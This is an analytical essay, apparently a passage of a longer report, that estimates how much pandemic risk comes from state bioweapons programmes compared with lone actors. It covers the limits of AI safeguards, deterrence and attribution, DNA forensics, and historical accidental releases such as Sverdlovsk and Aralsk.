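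### Adding a state programme to the sum

An illustrative example compares Righetti's lone actors with one way a state programme could cause a pandemic. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some state programme holds an agent that could cause one. If it does, suppose there is a 10% chance each year that a worker becomes infected, and a 15% chance that the infection then spreads widely. (The section on accidental release discusses the evidence for such figures.) Multiplying the three gives 0.15% a year, the same as Righetti's estimate for lone actors without AI, so each contributes half of their sum.

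| | Lone actors | State programme | Lone actors' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 0.15% | 0.15% | 50% |
| AI helps only lone actors | 1.0% | 0.15% | 87% |
| AI also makes a dangerous state programme more likely | 1.0% | 0.9% | 53% |

In the last row, the chance that a state programme holds such an agent rises from 10% to 60%, perhaps because AI makes one easier to develop or because governments fear that their rivals are developing one. Lone actors still lead narrowly. If we used the reviewers' median of 0.6% for lone actors instead of Righetti's 1.0%, lone actors' share would be 40% and the state programme would lead.

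The uncertainty in Righetti's estimate is enough on its own to change whether states or lone actors account for more of the risk. His 90% range for lone actors with AI runs from 0.15% to 13% a year. If the state risk is 0.9%, lone actors account for between 14% and 94% of the combined risk.

The example assumes that every pandemic kills the same number of people. If the state's agent killed ten times as many, lone actors would account for 40% of the expected deaths in the second row instead of 87%. All of the state risk in the example comes from accidents, so an analyst who counted only deliberate attacks would put it at zero.

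An even split can also be misleading because the 10% reflects our uncertainty about whether any programme holds such an agent. If one does, the yearly risk from it is 1.5%, ten times the risk from lone actors without AI, and the state accounts for 91% of the total. If none does, lone actors account for all of it. The 50% share is a reasonable average for someone who doesn't know which is true, but it isn't the real split in either case. Good intelligence about a single programme could therefore change the ranking more than a better estimate of how many lone actors there are.

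### How much risk safeguards leave

These shares matter to anyone who argues that an AI system is safe because its safeguards stop a certain kind of attacker. Let c be the share of the risk that comes from attackers the safeguards can affect, and let e be the fraction of those attackers' expected harm that the safeguards prevent. The fraction of the total risk that remains is 1 − ec.

Suppose the safeguards stop 90% of attacks by non-state actors, do nothing about states, and are equally good at stopping mild and deadly attacks.

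| Non-state actors' share of the risk (c) | Risk that remains when e = 90% |
|---|---|
| 95% | 14.5% |
| 65% | 41.5% |
| 20% | 82% |

The top two rows use the ends of the forum post's range for non-state actors, and the bottom row represents the view that states account for most of the risk. The same safeguards remove most of the risk on one view and less than a fifth on another. Improving them helps little if the attackers they stop account for little of the risk. For example, if non-state actors contribute 20% of the risk, stopping 99% of their attacks instead of 90% only reduces the remaining risk from 82% to about 80% of the original total.

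A test that counts blocked attempts may overestimate e, because the people who get past a safeguard are likely to be the most capable. If safeguards block 90% of attacks, but the other 10% would have caused 40% of the deaths expected without safeguards, then e is 60% rather than 90%. With c at 65%, the remaining risk would be 61% instead of 41.5%.

Safeguards that only deny people help from AI also can't remove the risk that existed without it. In Righetti's model, perfect safeguards of this kind would cut the lone-actor risk from 1.0% to 0.15%, a reduction of 85%. A developer therefore couldn't achieve a 90% reduction in this case through refusals alone. Reducing the risk further would take measures that also stop attackers who don't use AI, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA.

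## Whether deterrence and attribution restrain states

The attempt rate for terrorists and lone attackers depends mostly on how many people want to cause mass death. Few governments want that for its own sake, so their attempt rate depends on what they expect an attack to gain and cost them. A state gains from an attack only if

benefit > (chance of attribution × chance of retaliation if attributed × cost of retaliation) + blowback

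Attribution means identifying the attacker with enough confidence to act. Blowback is harm to the attacker's own side. The benefit is what the attack would achieve beyond what the state's other weapons could. Each term is the leaders' own estimate, because leaders respond to the consequences they expect.

Suppose an attack with a contagious disease would bring a benefit of 50. The other numbers in this table are also invented.

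| Attacker | Chance of attribution | Chance of retaliation if attributed | Cost of retaliation | Blowback | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable government | 60% | 80% | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| Regime facing collapse | 60% | 80% | 20 | 20 | 30 |
| Covert attacker | 5% | 80% | 500 | 100 | 120 |
| State that has protected its own population | 60% | 80% | 500 | 5 | 245 |
| Covert attacker that has protected its own population | 5% | 80% | 500 | 5 | 25 |

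The threat of retaliation doesn't restrain a regime facing collapse, because leaders who expect to lose power and perhaps their lives have little left to lose. They may also have stopped caring what happens to their people. A state that secretly released a contagious disease would gain from the attack if it could both hide its role and protect its own population. It would need to do both, because other countries could retaliate and the disease could spread back to its people. Secrecy might be enough for a weapon that doesn't spread, since it poses little danger to the attacker's own population.

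Attribution doesn't have to be certain to deter. With these numbers, the state that has protected its population would hold back if it thought the chance of exposure was above 11%. But if the worst it feared was a loss of 40 from a round of sanctions, even certain exposure and punishment would not stop it.

Deterrence depends on leaders weighing risks sensibly, and the leaders of states with biological weapons may be worse than average at this. Gregory Lewis, co-author of the Manheim and Lewis list of incidents, makes this point in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons*, a 2024 essay collection from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI). Personal dictatorships are more likely to defy international law, misjudge their opponents and split into factions, and secret programmes get little outside criticism.

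### Retaliation

Iraq is the closest thing to a test of whether threats work. In the 1980s, Saddam Hussein's government used chemical weapons against Iran and against Iraqi Kurds, neither of whom could threaten comparable retaliation. By the 1991 Gulf War it also had biological weapons, but it used neither chemical nor biological weapons against the coalition led by the United States, which had made veiled threats of nuclear retaliation. Iraqi officials later told United Nations inspectors that commanders had authority to launch both if nuclear weapons hit Baghdad. Japan's chemical and biological attacks on China fit the same pattern, since China could not threaten comparable retaliation either.

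Nazi Germany is a better example than Iraq of how a cornered government behaves, because the coalition stopped well short of overthrowing Saddam. Germany had nerve agents that its enemies lacked, and it fell in 1945 without using them in battle. Historians give several reasons, including a mistaken belief that the Allies had similar weapons. A collapsing regime also depends on officers who may expect to survive the war and stand trial, so they may refuse a desperate leader's order to use such weapons.

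Even so, regimes facing collapse could account for most of the risk of a deliberate state attack. Suppose a state with a contagious weapon has a one in 100,000 chance of using it in an ordinary year and a one in 100 chance in a year when the regime is about to fall. If such a crisis comes once in 200 years, the state would attack about once in 17,000 years, and crisis years would account for five-sixths of the risk. If an attack killed 100 million people, the state would pose more risk than today's lone actors but less than lone actors with much more capable AI, based on Righetti's median estimates. A long peaceful record under stable governments would be almost no evidence of how a state would act in a crisis.

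Deterrence could also fail because nobody punishes an attacker who has been identified. After the Second World War, the United States gave the scientists who ran Japan's biological weapons programme immunity in exchange for their data. More recently, Russia blocked the renewal of the body that identified those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria, as Yassif, Korol and Kane describe in the NTI collection. At least 27 countries expelled Russian diplomats after the 2018 nerve agent poisonings in the English city of Salisbury, but nobody has brought the perpetrators to justice. These chemical attacks were small compared with a pandemic, and a country that had lost a million people would probably respond far more violently. The weak responses matter more for a government considering a limited attack, which could still cause a pandemic by accident.

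How much proof a victim needs before retaliating also depends on its strength. Lewis points out that the United States could retaliate alone, so it would only need to convince itself of who was responsible. A weaker country would have to persuade allies, who might want better evidence and have their own reasons to doubt it.

### Blowback

Blowback should restrain a state even if nobody ever identifies it as the attacker. The blog post *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020) argues that a state would deliberately release a disease expected to devastate its own population only in bizarre circumstances of "national suicide". Emma Curran and Nir Eyal go further in the NTI collection, arguing that germs enhanced to cause pandemics are too hard to control to be useful for attacking an enemy or deterring one. CNAS also thinks the imprecision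 of biological weapons makes large state attacks unlikely in the near term.

Some historical evidence supports this. Japanese troops reportedly suffered thousands of casualties from their own army's biological attacks in China. But the danger of harming its own side didn't stop the Soviet Union from stockpiling smallpox.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie suggest that a government might want a weapon that could destroy everyone because rivals might not attack if they believed it would use the weapon in response. This only works if the rivals know about the weapon, as Lewis points out, and the Soviet Union hid its programme. Deterrence therefore can't have been the main purpose of the Soviet smallpox stockpile, though it might motivate a future government without nuclear weapons.

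Blowback also restrains only leaders who expect it. Yassif, Korol and Kane warn that a biological attack on a limited target could spread much more widely than the attacker intended. A government might wrongly believe that a disease would stay in one region, and so put a low number in the last term of the rule.

A state could try to reduce blowback by vaccinating its population, but this would be hard to hide. Other governments would notice a national campaign against a disease that nobody had, and they would remember it if the disease later appeared abroad. Protection therefore tends to raise the chance of attribution, so the combination in the last row of the table is harder to achieve than either part alone. A dictator who cared only about a small circle could vaccinate far fewer people, which would be easier to hide.

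### The convention and the taboo

The Biological Weapons Convention has banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons since 1975, but it can do little to detect a violation. Yassif, Korol and Kane reported that the convention had an annual budget of $1.5 million and three full-time staff. Its members abandoned talks on a verification system in 2001, when the United States opposed it, and in 2022 they set up a working group to reconsider the question. Members are supposed to send each other regular reports on their biological research, but by December 2023, 47 had never sent one.

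The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, and even a detailed inspection might not reveal the purpose of a laboratory's work, because vaccine researchers and weapons researchers handle some of the same germs. The United Nations Secretary-General can order an investigation when a country alleges that someone has used biological weapons, but no Secretary-General had done so by the time of the NTI collection.

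The record since the treaty came into force is better than these weaknesses suggest. In a review cited in the NTI collection, the biological weapons historian Seth Carus examined 44 countries suspected of pursuing biological weapons since 1915 and concluded that 23 had, or probably had, a programme at some point. Most of the 23 had given it up by the time they signed the treaty. This could mean that the treaty works, or that countries sign when they have already lost interest. Britain and the United States ended their programmes before the treaty existed. The Soviet Union signed it and expanded its own programme, which is the clearest evidence that the ban can fail against a determined government.

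The moral taboo behind the treaty may restrain states more than the legal text does. No government admits to having biological weapons, though several are proud of their nuclear ones. Michelle Bentley argues in the NTI collection that policymakers have largely ignored the taboo and should build more of their policy around it. A government that broke it could lose allies and the loyalty of its scientists.

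However, a taboo can lead a state to hide a programme instead of ending it. Chemical weapons carry a similar stigma, and their treaty has a professional inspectorate, but the Syrian government kept using them after joining the treaty in 2013. Lewis adds that breaking the taboo could be part of the attraction for a leader who wants to terrify opponents or seem unpredictable.

### Better weapons

A government at war can usually achieve its aims without biological weapons. Missiles and bombs immediately destroy the target the commander chose, while a disease takes days or weeks to work and may never infect the enemy's army. A nuclear weapon is also a much more convincing deterrent than a biological one. This was part of President Nixon's reasoning when he ended the American biological weapons programme.

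But nuclear weapons didn't quickly replace biological ones. According to the programme dates that Millett and Snyder-Beattie collected, Britain ended its biological programme five years after its first nuclear test, France after 12 years, the United States after 24 and the Soviet Union after 43. The argument is weaker still for governments that can't get nuclear weapons and might see biological ones as a cheaper substitute, which was Iraq's position.

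The blog post on accidental release uses nuclear weapons to put an upper limit on the chance of deliberate biological attack. The argument is that states almost never use nuclear weapons and have even less reason to use a pandemic weapon that would kill their own people. That seems right for open attacks by stable governments, but the limit is loose. The nine nuclear powers have held their weapons for a combined 520 years or so, and the absence of any nuclear attack since 1945 is statistically compatible with a rate as high as one attack per country every 170 years. A far lower rate could still mean that states account for most of the risk. The comparison also does not hold for covert attacks, because a nuclear explosion, unlike a pandemic, could not be mistaken for a natural event.

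### What investigators can establish

Before anyone can retaliate for an outbreak, investigators have to establish whether it was natural, whether someone released the germ on purpose, who did it and who gave the order. Epidemiology, genetic analysis and intelligence each help answer some of these questions.

Epidemiologists work out when and where the victims caught the disease. A sudden cluster of cases along the path of the wind suggests a single release into the air, while a slow spread from farms suggests a natural source. But epidemiologists can easily miss an attack that resembles an ordinary outbreak. In 1984, members of a religious movement in Oregon deliberately gave 751 people food poisoning, which health officials blamed on restaurant workers. The truth came out about a year later, when the movement's leader publicly accused some of his followers.

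Genetic analysis can identify the strain, compare it with samples from laboratories and sometimes reveal that a person has altered it, but it can't show who released it. After the anthrax letters of 2001, scientists matched the bacteria to a flask in Bruce Ivins's laboratory. Other people also had access to the flask, so the FBI had to rely on other evidence to accuse Ivins. It had spent years investigating the wrong scientist before it concentrated on Ivins, who died in 2008 before he could stand trial. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that the scientific evidence alone couldn't establish where the anthrax came from.

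Only intelligence, such as a defector's account or an intercepted message, is likely to reveal that a government ordered an attack, because laboratory tests can't connect an outbreak to a ministry. But intelligence agencies often can't publish this evidence without exposing their sources, and many governments would not accept an American accusation on trust after the mistake about Iraqi weapons in 2002. Suspicions can also be wrong. Of the 44 suspected countries that Carus reviewed, 18, or about 40%, had probably never had a programme.

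### How accurately DNA points to its designer

Genetic engineers can usually achieve the same result in several ways, and their choices depend on training, habits and resources. *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (Lewis and colleagues, 2020) calls the pattern of these choices a "methodological signature". A computer model can learn these signatures from DNA whose designer is known, then guess who designed a new piece of DNA.

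Researchers have tested whether engineered DNA can be traced to the laboratory it came from, using plasmids, small rings of DNA that laboratories commonly use as tools. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) trained a model on about 42,000 sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Its top prediction was correct 48% of the time, and the correct laboratory was among its top ten predictions 70% of the time. In *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*, Alley, Turpin and colleagues (2020) reached 70% for the top prediction among more than 1,300 laboratories. In *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment*, Wang, Kille and colleagues (2021) did slightly better by comparing sequences directly, reporting 76% for the top prediction and 85% for the top ten.

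The best teams in a public competition then beat earlier models by ten percentage points, according to *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, both in how often their first guess was the right laboratory and in how often their top ten guesses included it. They were also much better at ruling laboratories out. In a crisis this could matter more than naming the culprit, because it might stop a government from retaliating against an innocent country.

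These percentages probably overstate how well the methods would work after an attack. The laboratories in the tests had shared their DNA openly and had no reason to disguise it, whereas a secret weapons programme wouldn't have contributed any examples. The models also learned from plasmids rather than whole viruses or bacteria. They rely on design choices, so they can reveal little about a germ that nobody has engineered. Alley and colleagues acknowledged that attribution was still considered an unsolved problem.

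No existing test of the DNA method would justify a war by itself, but the result can still be useful alongside other evidence. Suppose the DNA pattern is ten times as likely if country X made the germ as if somebody else did. If investigators had used intelligence to estimate a 5% chance that X was responsible, the genetic evidence would raise it to 34%. A 50% chance would rise to 91%. Alley and colleagues designed their model to give accurate probabilities so that investigators could combine them with other evidence.

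### How long doubt can last

It took the outside world more than a decade to confirm that the 1979 anthrax outbreak at Sverdlovsk came from a weapons programme. American intelligence agencies suspected a nearby military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and in 1988 it sent doctors to the United States to present evidence for this. The doctors convinced many American scientists.

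In 1992, President Yeltsin contradicted the official story, saying that the military had caused the outbreak. An American and Russian team then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory, and farm animals had died farther away along the same line. The team published its results in 1994, fifteen years after the first deaths.

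Sverdlovsk was an accident rather than an attack, but it shows how much a government can do to delay attribution on its own territory, where it controls the hospitals, records and witnesses. A country investigating an attack on its own population would have better access to the evidence, but it would still have to connect the germ to a foreign laboratory it couldn't visit.

Doubt about the anthrax outbreak in Rhodesia has lasted even longer, for more than forty years. Manheim and Lewis list it as a deliberate attack, but other specialists think it was natural. The origin of COVID-19 remains disputed too. American intelligence agencies agreed in 2021 that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, but disagreed about whether it had come from an animal or a laboratory. In a crisis, a government would have to decide whether to retaliate long before scientists settled questions like these.

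Lewis guesses that effective attribution would reduce biological weapons activity worldwide by 10–25%. He thinks about half the attraction of these weapons is that they can be used covertly, and that attribution could remove at most half of that. Attribution wouldn't deter a government that was willing to attack openly. If this one specialist's guess is right, better forensics would leave most of the problem unsolved.

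### Whether AI helps the investigator or the attacker

Genetic attribution already relies heavily on AI, and governments want AI to do more of it. In 2026 the Pentagon's research agency DARPA launched a competition to trace biological sequences through enormous datasets in almost real time, according to its announcement in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* (2026). CGSR (2026), a security research centre at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reported after a workshop that AI could help with detection and attribution, and that the necessary technologies were largely available but nobody had combined them into a working system.

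AI companies could also provide evidence, since their records might show who had asked for help. But in the five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026, users had hidden which country they were in, according to War on the Rocks. A state that used its own model would also leave no records at another company.

AI could make attribution harder if it replaced the human choices that now identify a germ's designer, because the germ might then reveal more about the software than about the people who used it. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* (2026) recommends new tools for recognising AI-designed germs, along with a national library of the patterns associated with particular laboratories.

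There is not enough evidence to determine whether AI does more to help attackers hide or to help investigators trace them. The published accuracy tests measure how well models identify people who aren't hiding, and a fair comparison would need one team to disguise its work while another tried to trace it. *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* (Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini, 2026) describes benefits to both defenders and attackers and proposes a research agenda. According to the blog post *Asymmetries in Biosecurity*, a 2025 RAND report concluded that biology currently favours the attacker, but that judgement is about attack and defence in general, and an attacker with a large advantage in causing harm could still be caught.

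### Whether non-state actors can be deterred

Threats of punishment won't stop attackers who want to kill everyone, and attribution matters little to a terrorist group that plans to claim the attack. But many non-state attackers try to avoid capture. Ted Kaczynski hid from the FBI for nearly 18 years, and whoever mailed the anthrax letters did so anonymously. These people had something to lose, so a higher chance of being caught might have deterred them somewhat.

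Groups that depend on public support have another reason to hold back. In August 1998 the Real IRA, an Irish republican group, killed 29 people with a car bomb in Omagh. The public reaction was so hostile, even among republicans, that the group announced a ceasefire within weeks, though it later resumed its attacks. Having a lot to lose did not restrain the Islamic State group, which was already fighting most of the countries that could have threatened it. It held territory and governed millions of people when it used chemical weapons in Iraq and Syria.

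Deterrence by denial works by making an attack seem likely to fail. It can influence even people who don't care about punishment, because few of them want to waste years on an attack that fails. If AI's help would encourage more people to try, as Righetti assumes, expecting to fail should discourage them. War on the Rocks argues that screening orders for synthetic DNA is the clearest opportunity to stop an attack, and good vaccines and early detection would reduce the harm from one that got through.

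Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues in the NTI collection against relying on defences to deter biological attacks. She says these defences are generally weak, and that basing policy on them could encourage states and terrorists by advertising the weakness. She would rather emphasise how much biological weapons cost and how often programmes have failed. Her objection applies most strongly to exaggerated claims about defences, which an attacker might see through, and less to screening and medical preparations, which save lives even when they deter nobody.

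### Whether a state would arm terrorists

The threat of punishment could deter a group's state sponsor even if nothing would deter the group itself. *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* (Lieber and Press, 2013) argues that a government that gave terrorists a nuclear weapon could not expect to stay anonymous. Lieber and Press found that, over about a decade, investigators identified the perpetrators of 97% of the terrorist attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or a major allied country. Tracing the group to its sponsor would then be fairly easy, because few countries sponsor terrorism and few groups have several sponsors. When they wrote, Pakistan was the only sponsor with nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would be as afraid to give terrorists a nuclear weapon as to use one.

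This is a strong argument about nuclear weapons, although it doesn't cover theft or an official acting without permission. It applies only partly to biological weapons. The 97% figure comes mostly from bombings and shootings, which are immediately recognisable as attacks and leave witnesses and physical evidence. An outbreak might not look like an attack. Even if investigators identified the group responsible, they couldn't infer that a state had supplied the weapon, because the group might have made it or taken it from an ordinary laboratory. The nuclear argument depends on there being few possible suppliers, but a biological weapon has many possible sources, and AI would add to them if it helped more groups succeed without a sponsor.

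Suppose investigators have a 70% chance of recognising the attack, a 60% chance of identifying the group if they do, and a 50% chance of then tracing it to its sponsor. The chance of exposing the sponsor is 21%. With the earlier numbers for a state that has protected its population, that is still enough to deter the state if the victim would retaliate 80% of the time. If doubts about the evidence reduced the chance of retaliation to 30%, the expected cost would fall to about 37, less than the benefit of 50, and the state would gain from supplying the weapon.

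Sponsors have other reasons to refuse. They would lose control over when and where the group used the weapon, and a contagious disease could reach them too. Leitenberg knew of no state that had helped terrorists get biological weapons. This is consistent with Lieber and Press's conclusion, though fear of exposure may not be the main reason.

### Blocking some attackers and deterring others

A RAND report published in August 2026 bases a strategy on these differences. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarised it in October. The report describes six kinds of attacker, from a poorly resourced individual or small group to a state with science and AI close to America's. A lone attacker with little training may fail if safeguards cut off information and materials. Those safeguards mostly can't block a state programme, so other countries have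 to deter it. Ideologically driven groups are fairly easy to disrupt but hard to deter. Yassif, Korol and Kane recommend much the same division.

The report, led by Steph Guerra, proposes nine overlapping measures and considers only events at least roughly ten times as bad as COVID-19. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports that Guerra told Axios AI hadn't yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. ScholarPeer calls the report a design brief rather than a forecast, and it should not be read as an estimate of who poses more risk. The claim that states are easier to deter than terrorists doesn't establish how reliably anyone can deter either group.

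The United States doesn't yet have the deterrent half of this strategy. National Defense University's *A Framework for Biological Weapons Deterrence*, based on research and workshops in 2025, found that the country lacked a comprehensive plan for deterring biological attacks. Some of RAND's measures would also be less effective if the United States adopted them alone, and the hardest would take more than four years to build. Until such measures are in place, the main restraints on a state with a contagious weapon are its fear of infecting its own people and its uncertainty about whether anyone would find out, neither of which offers much protection against an accident.

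## Accidental and unauthorised release from state weapons programmes

A government that never intends to use a contagious weapon can still start a pandemic if an infected worker carries the disease home. Carl Shulman's *What do historical statistics teach us about the accidental release of pandemic bioweapons?* (2020) argues that such accidents could be a bigger danger than deliberate attacks if a future programme succeeded in making a pandemic weapon.

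Shulman assumes that states would deliberately use a biological weapon no more often than they launch nuclear attacks, apparently less than once in centuries for each nuclear power, because using such a weapon would amount to national suicide. The Soviet biological weapons programme let dangerous germs reach the public more than once in about a decade. Shulman concludes that accidental release is at least ten times as likely as deliberate use.

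### Infections among laboratory staff

Shulman starts with American figures cited by the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Tom Inglesby. High-containment laboratories that handled tightly regulated germs had four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years. Laboratories at the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases had three infections in 634,500 hours of work between 1982 and 2003, or about one for every 100 years of full-time work.

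If the Soviet programme had 50,000 staff for 20 years, they worked a million person-years, which implies about 10,000 infections at the American rate. If only its 10,000 or so scientists faced a comparable danger, the estimate falls to 2,000. The American rate is based on only three infections, so the true rate could plausibly have been five times lower or nearly three times higher, which widens the range to roughly 400–28,000.

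The American weapons programme had 423 infections between 1943 and 1969, or about 16 a year, according to a review of its records that Manheim and Lewis cite. Shulman thinks the Soviet programme was more than ten times larger. At ten times the American rate, it would have had over 3,000 infections in 20 years, which is within his estimated range. The American record begins before modern safety equipment and vaccines, but Soviet standards may also have been poor.

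Most of these infections would not have been fatal. In a review of 3,921 laboratory infections up to 1974, about 4% of the patients died. At that rate, roughly 80 to 400 people in the Soviet programme would have died. The defector Ken Alibek thought that accidents had killed dozens of the programme's staff, perhaps more than 100.

### Accidents that reached the public

Shulman takes many of his Soviet examples from Alibek's memoir but warns of concerns about its reliability. The Los Angeles Times' *Selling the threat of bioterrorism* reports that American officials still valued Alibek's description of the Soviet programme, but that his other claims had raised doubts about him. In early 2003 he said there was "no doubt" that Saddam Hussein had weapons of mass destruction. Other sources also provide evidence for the most important accidents.

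One of the earliest accidental releases from a state weapons programme was in 1937. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) describes how Abram Berlin, the deputy director of a military institute, caught plague while working on a vaccine and travelled to Moscow without knowing he was infected. He infected two other people, and all three died. Health authorities stopped the outbreak, and the government moved the institute to an island.

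The 1979 anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk happened because workers had removed a filter and nobody replaced it. Anthrax doesn't normally pass from person to person, so the victims didn't start a wider epidemic.

The outbreak at Aralsk, a port in Soviet Kazakhstan, was potentially much worse because it was smallpox. In 1971 a young fisheries expert fell ill around the end of a research voyage on the Aral Sea, where the Soviet military tested biological weapons on an island. She infected her younger brother, and the disease spread to eight more people. Three of the ten patients died, all of them unvaccinated. Officials vaccinated nearly 50,000 residents in under two weeks, isolated hundreds of people and stopped almost all transport into and out of the city. They kept the outbreak secret from the World Health Organization.

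The official Soviet report suggested that she had caught smallpox in a port, or that it had come from Afghanistan, where the disease still circulated. But in 2002 she told an American physician, Alan Zelicoff, that she had never left the ship, and the date she gave for her illness is consistent with infection while the ship was near the island. Pyotr Burgasov, a former senior Soviet health official, also said that a weapons test had infected her, but he is a poor witness because he had defended the false story that contaminated meat caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak. Tucker and Zilinskas's *The 1971 Smallpox Epidemic in Aralsk, Kazakhstan, and the Soviet Biological Warfare Program* (2002), which includes Zelicoff's analysis, calls a weapons test the likely source. Rigdon and Fricker's *Smallpox Aralsk Incident* describes the evidence as circumstantial.

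### Why no pandemic followed

The Soviet programme worked almost entirely on agents that don't spread well between people. Shulman lists 33 diseases of people, animals and crops that it reportedly studied. He thinks only smallpox and influenza could have kept spreading from person to person in the conditions of the 1980s, with each patient infecting more than one other on average. The programme vaccinated its staff against smallpox, and the known strains of influenza killed a much smaller proportion of patients than smallpox did.

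According to Shulman, the programme tried to develop deadlier contagious weapons but failed with the technology of the time. Its record therefore provides little reassurance about a future programme that succeeds.

Contagious diseases have also escaped from laboratories elsewhere. Between 1963 and 1978, three escapes from British laboratories caused at least 80 cases of smallpox, while travellers brought in only four. After the SARS epidemic of 2003, the virus escaped from laboratories six times, four of them from the same laboratory in Beijing. In one of the Beijing escapes, the virus spread outside the laboratory and killed a researcher's mother, but none of the six started another epidemic.

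One possible exception is the influenza of 1977–78, which infected millions of people. The strain had last circulated around 1950, and scientists are nearly certain that human action brought it back. It may have escaped from weapons research, come from a vaccine trial or even been released deliberately. Most people over 20 had some immunity from earlier strains, which limited the harm.

A simulation that Lipsitch and Inglesby cite gives a 10–20% chance that one laboratory worker infected with a contagious influenza strain would start an outbreak that escaped control. Simpler models give 5–60%. The six contained SARS escapes are compatible with the 15% used in the earlier worked example, since at that rate six escapes have a 38% chance of all being contained.

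### Accidents compared with attacks

Shulman's factor of ten compares deliberate attacks with releases of any germ, and most releases would not start a pandemic. If a programme let a contagious disease reach the public once a decade, and 15% of these releases spread widely, it would cause a pandemic about once in 67 years. That is only about 2.5 times the earlier upper limit for nuclear use, which was one attack per country every 170 years. But that limit is close to the most pessimistic reading of the record. The real rate of deliberate use is probably much lower, so accidents could still be ten times as likely as deliberate use to cause a pandemic.

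The forum post that ranks non-state actors first also ranks accidents above attacks. Its figure of more than 80% for accidental or unauthorised release makes such releases at least four times as important as deliberate use by states. The post also includes a good objection, which is that a government would be most likely to use biological weapons in the same crises that lead to nuclear war, and humanity might find it much harder to survive both together.

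The post still gives states only about 15% of the total risk. Shulman doesn't contradict this, because he doesn't estimate the risk from terrorists. But the post is consistent with his accident rates only if a programme with a pandemic weapon is unlikely to exist. If 100 people worked with such a weapon, they would have about one infection a year and a 14% yearly chance of starting a pandemic. Suppose non-state actors had a 1% yearly chance of starting one, which is Righetti's central estimate for lone actors with AI. The post's shares would then imply a state risk of about 0.19% a year, and a chance of little more than 1% that a programme of this size exists.

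### Whether old accident rates still apply

Manheim and Lewis think that accidents in weapons laboratories are almost certainly less likely than they used to be, because people understand safety better. American laboratories that handle the most dangerous germs still report one or two infections a year, along with hundreds of possible releases. Investigators find no obvious cause for most laboratory infections, so following the rules wouldn't prevent all of them.

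Official records also miss many infections. An anonymous survey of Belgian laboratories covering 2007–2012 found 74 to 95 infections beyond the three publicly known. A secret programme would probably be worse at learning from its mistakes, since it can't invite outside inspectors and its staff may be afraid to admit an error. Two scientists at Vector, a Russian virology centre that had belonged to Biopreparat, died after needle accidents, one of Marburg virus in 1988 and the other of Ebola in 2004.

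Shulman's main infection rate comes from fairly modern American laboratories, so it doesn't just reflect careless Soviet practice. Even if a new programme were ten times safer, 100 people working with a pandemic weapon would together have a 1.5% chance of starting a pandemic each year.

### Whether a government would build what it cannot contain

A government that understood these numbers would have good reason not to build such a weapon. Shulman thinks the weapon would endanger its owner much more than it could help. The Soviet smallpox programme shows that a government may accept some of this danger, but a smallpox vaccine existed, which made the decision less reckless. The programme is therefore weaker evidence that a government would keep a contagious weapon it had no protection against.

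Alibek claims that the Soviet programme aimed to develop weapons that caused incurable diseases. Such claims call for caution because, according to Zilinskas, even managers at Biopreparat lacked the clearance to know about decisions at the highest level. The relevant official documents remain secret. Alibek is therefore a better source on what happened in the laboratories than on what the leadership intended.

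But governments don't always weigh the dangers before they start a programme. Zilinskas argues that Soviet biologists promoted military uses of genetic engineering partly because their science had fallen behind and military support would help them catch up. Scientists who want money for research can persuade a government to begin work on a weapon it has no sensible plan to use.

### What the absence of an engineered pandemic shows

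Shulman points out that if large programmes with pandemic weapons have frequent accidents, the absence of any known engineered pandemic is evidence that no such programme exists. The strength of that evidence depends on the size and safety of the programme. In the table, a hypothetical analyst starts with a 10% chance that a programme of each kind had existed for the past 20 years.

| Programme | Yearly chance of a pandemic | Chance of 20 years without one | Chance that the programme exists, given 20 years without one |
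|---|---|---|---|
| 100 workers, one infection a year, 15% of infections spread widely | 14% | 5% | 0.6% |
| 10 workers, one infection in 10 years, 15% spread widely | 1.5% | 74% | 7.6% |
| 10 very careful workers, one infection in 100 years, 5% spread widely | 0.05% | 99% | 9.9% |

Twenty years without a known release is strong evidence against a large, careless programme, but almost no evidence against a small, careful one and none against a programme still trying to make its first contagious weapon.

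The argument assumes that the world would recognise an engineered pandemic, but the dispute over COVID-19 shows how hard this can be. According to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the CIA has leaned towards a laboratory leak with low confidence, though that is a claim about an accident, not a weapon. Smaller accidents are much easier to hide. One author has alleged that a leak from a Russian weapons programme in 1999 put 69 people in hospital and killed six, but nobody has confirmed it.

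### Insiders and the anthrax letters

Someone inside a programme might also release an agent on purpose without orders. The best-known possible case is the anthrax letters of 2001, which the FBI blamed on Bruce Ivins. No court tested the accusation, and the scientific evidence supported a link between the anthrax and his flask but did not prove it, according to KUNC's *FBI Faulted for Overstating Science in Anthrax Case* (2011).

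If the FBI was right, the attacker was a trusted scientist in a defensive programme. Threatening to retaliate against a government does little to deter such a person. Manheim and Lewis suggest that governments could reduce the danger by training fewer scientists to work with dangerous pathogens. Terrorist groups have tried and failed to use such pathogens, so a large defensive programme may create more risk of terrorism than it prevents.

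In a careless programme with a weapon that could cause a pandemic, accidents would probably cause far more pandemics than unauthorised release by insiders. Righetti assumes 0.3 attempts a year for every million trained biologists. Even if weapons scientists were 100 times as willing, there would be one attempt for every 33,000 person-years of work, compared with one accidental infection for every 100. If every attempt succeeded and 15% of the accidental infections spread widely, accidents would cause 50 times as many pandemics as insiders.

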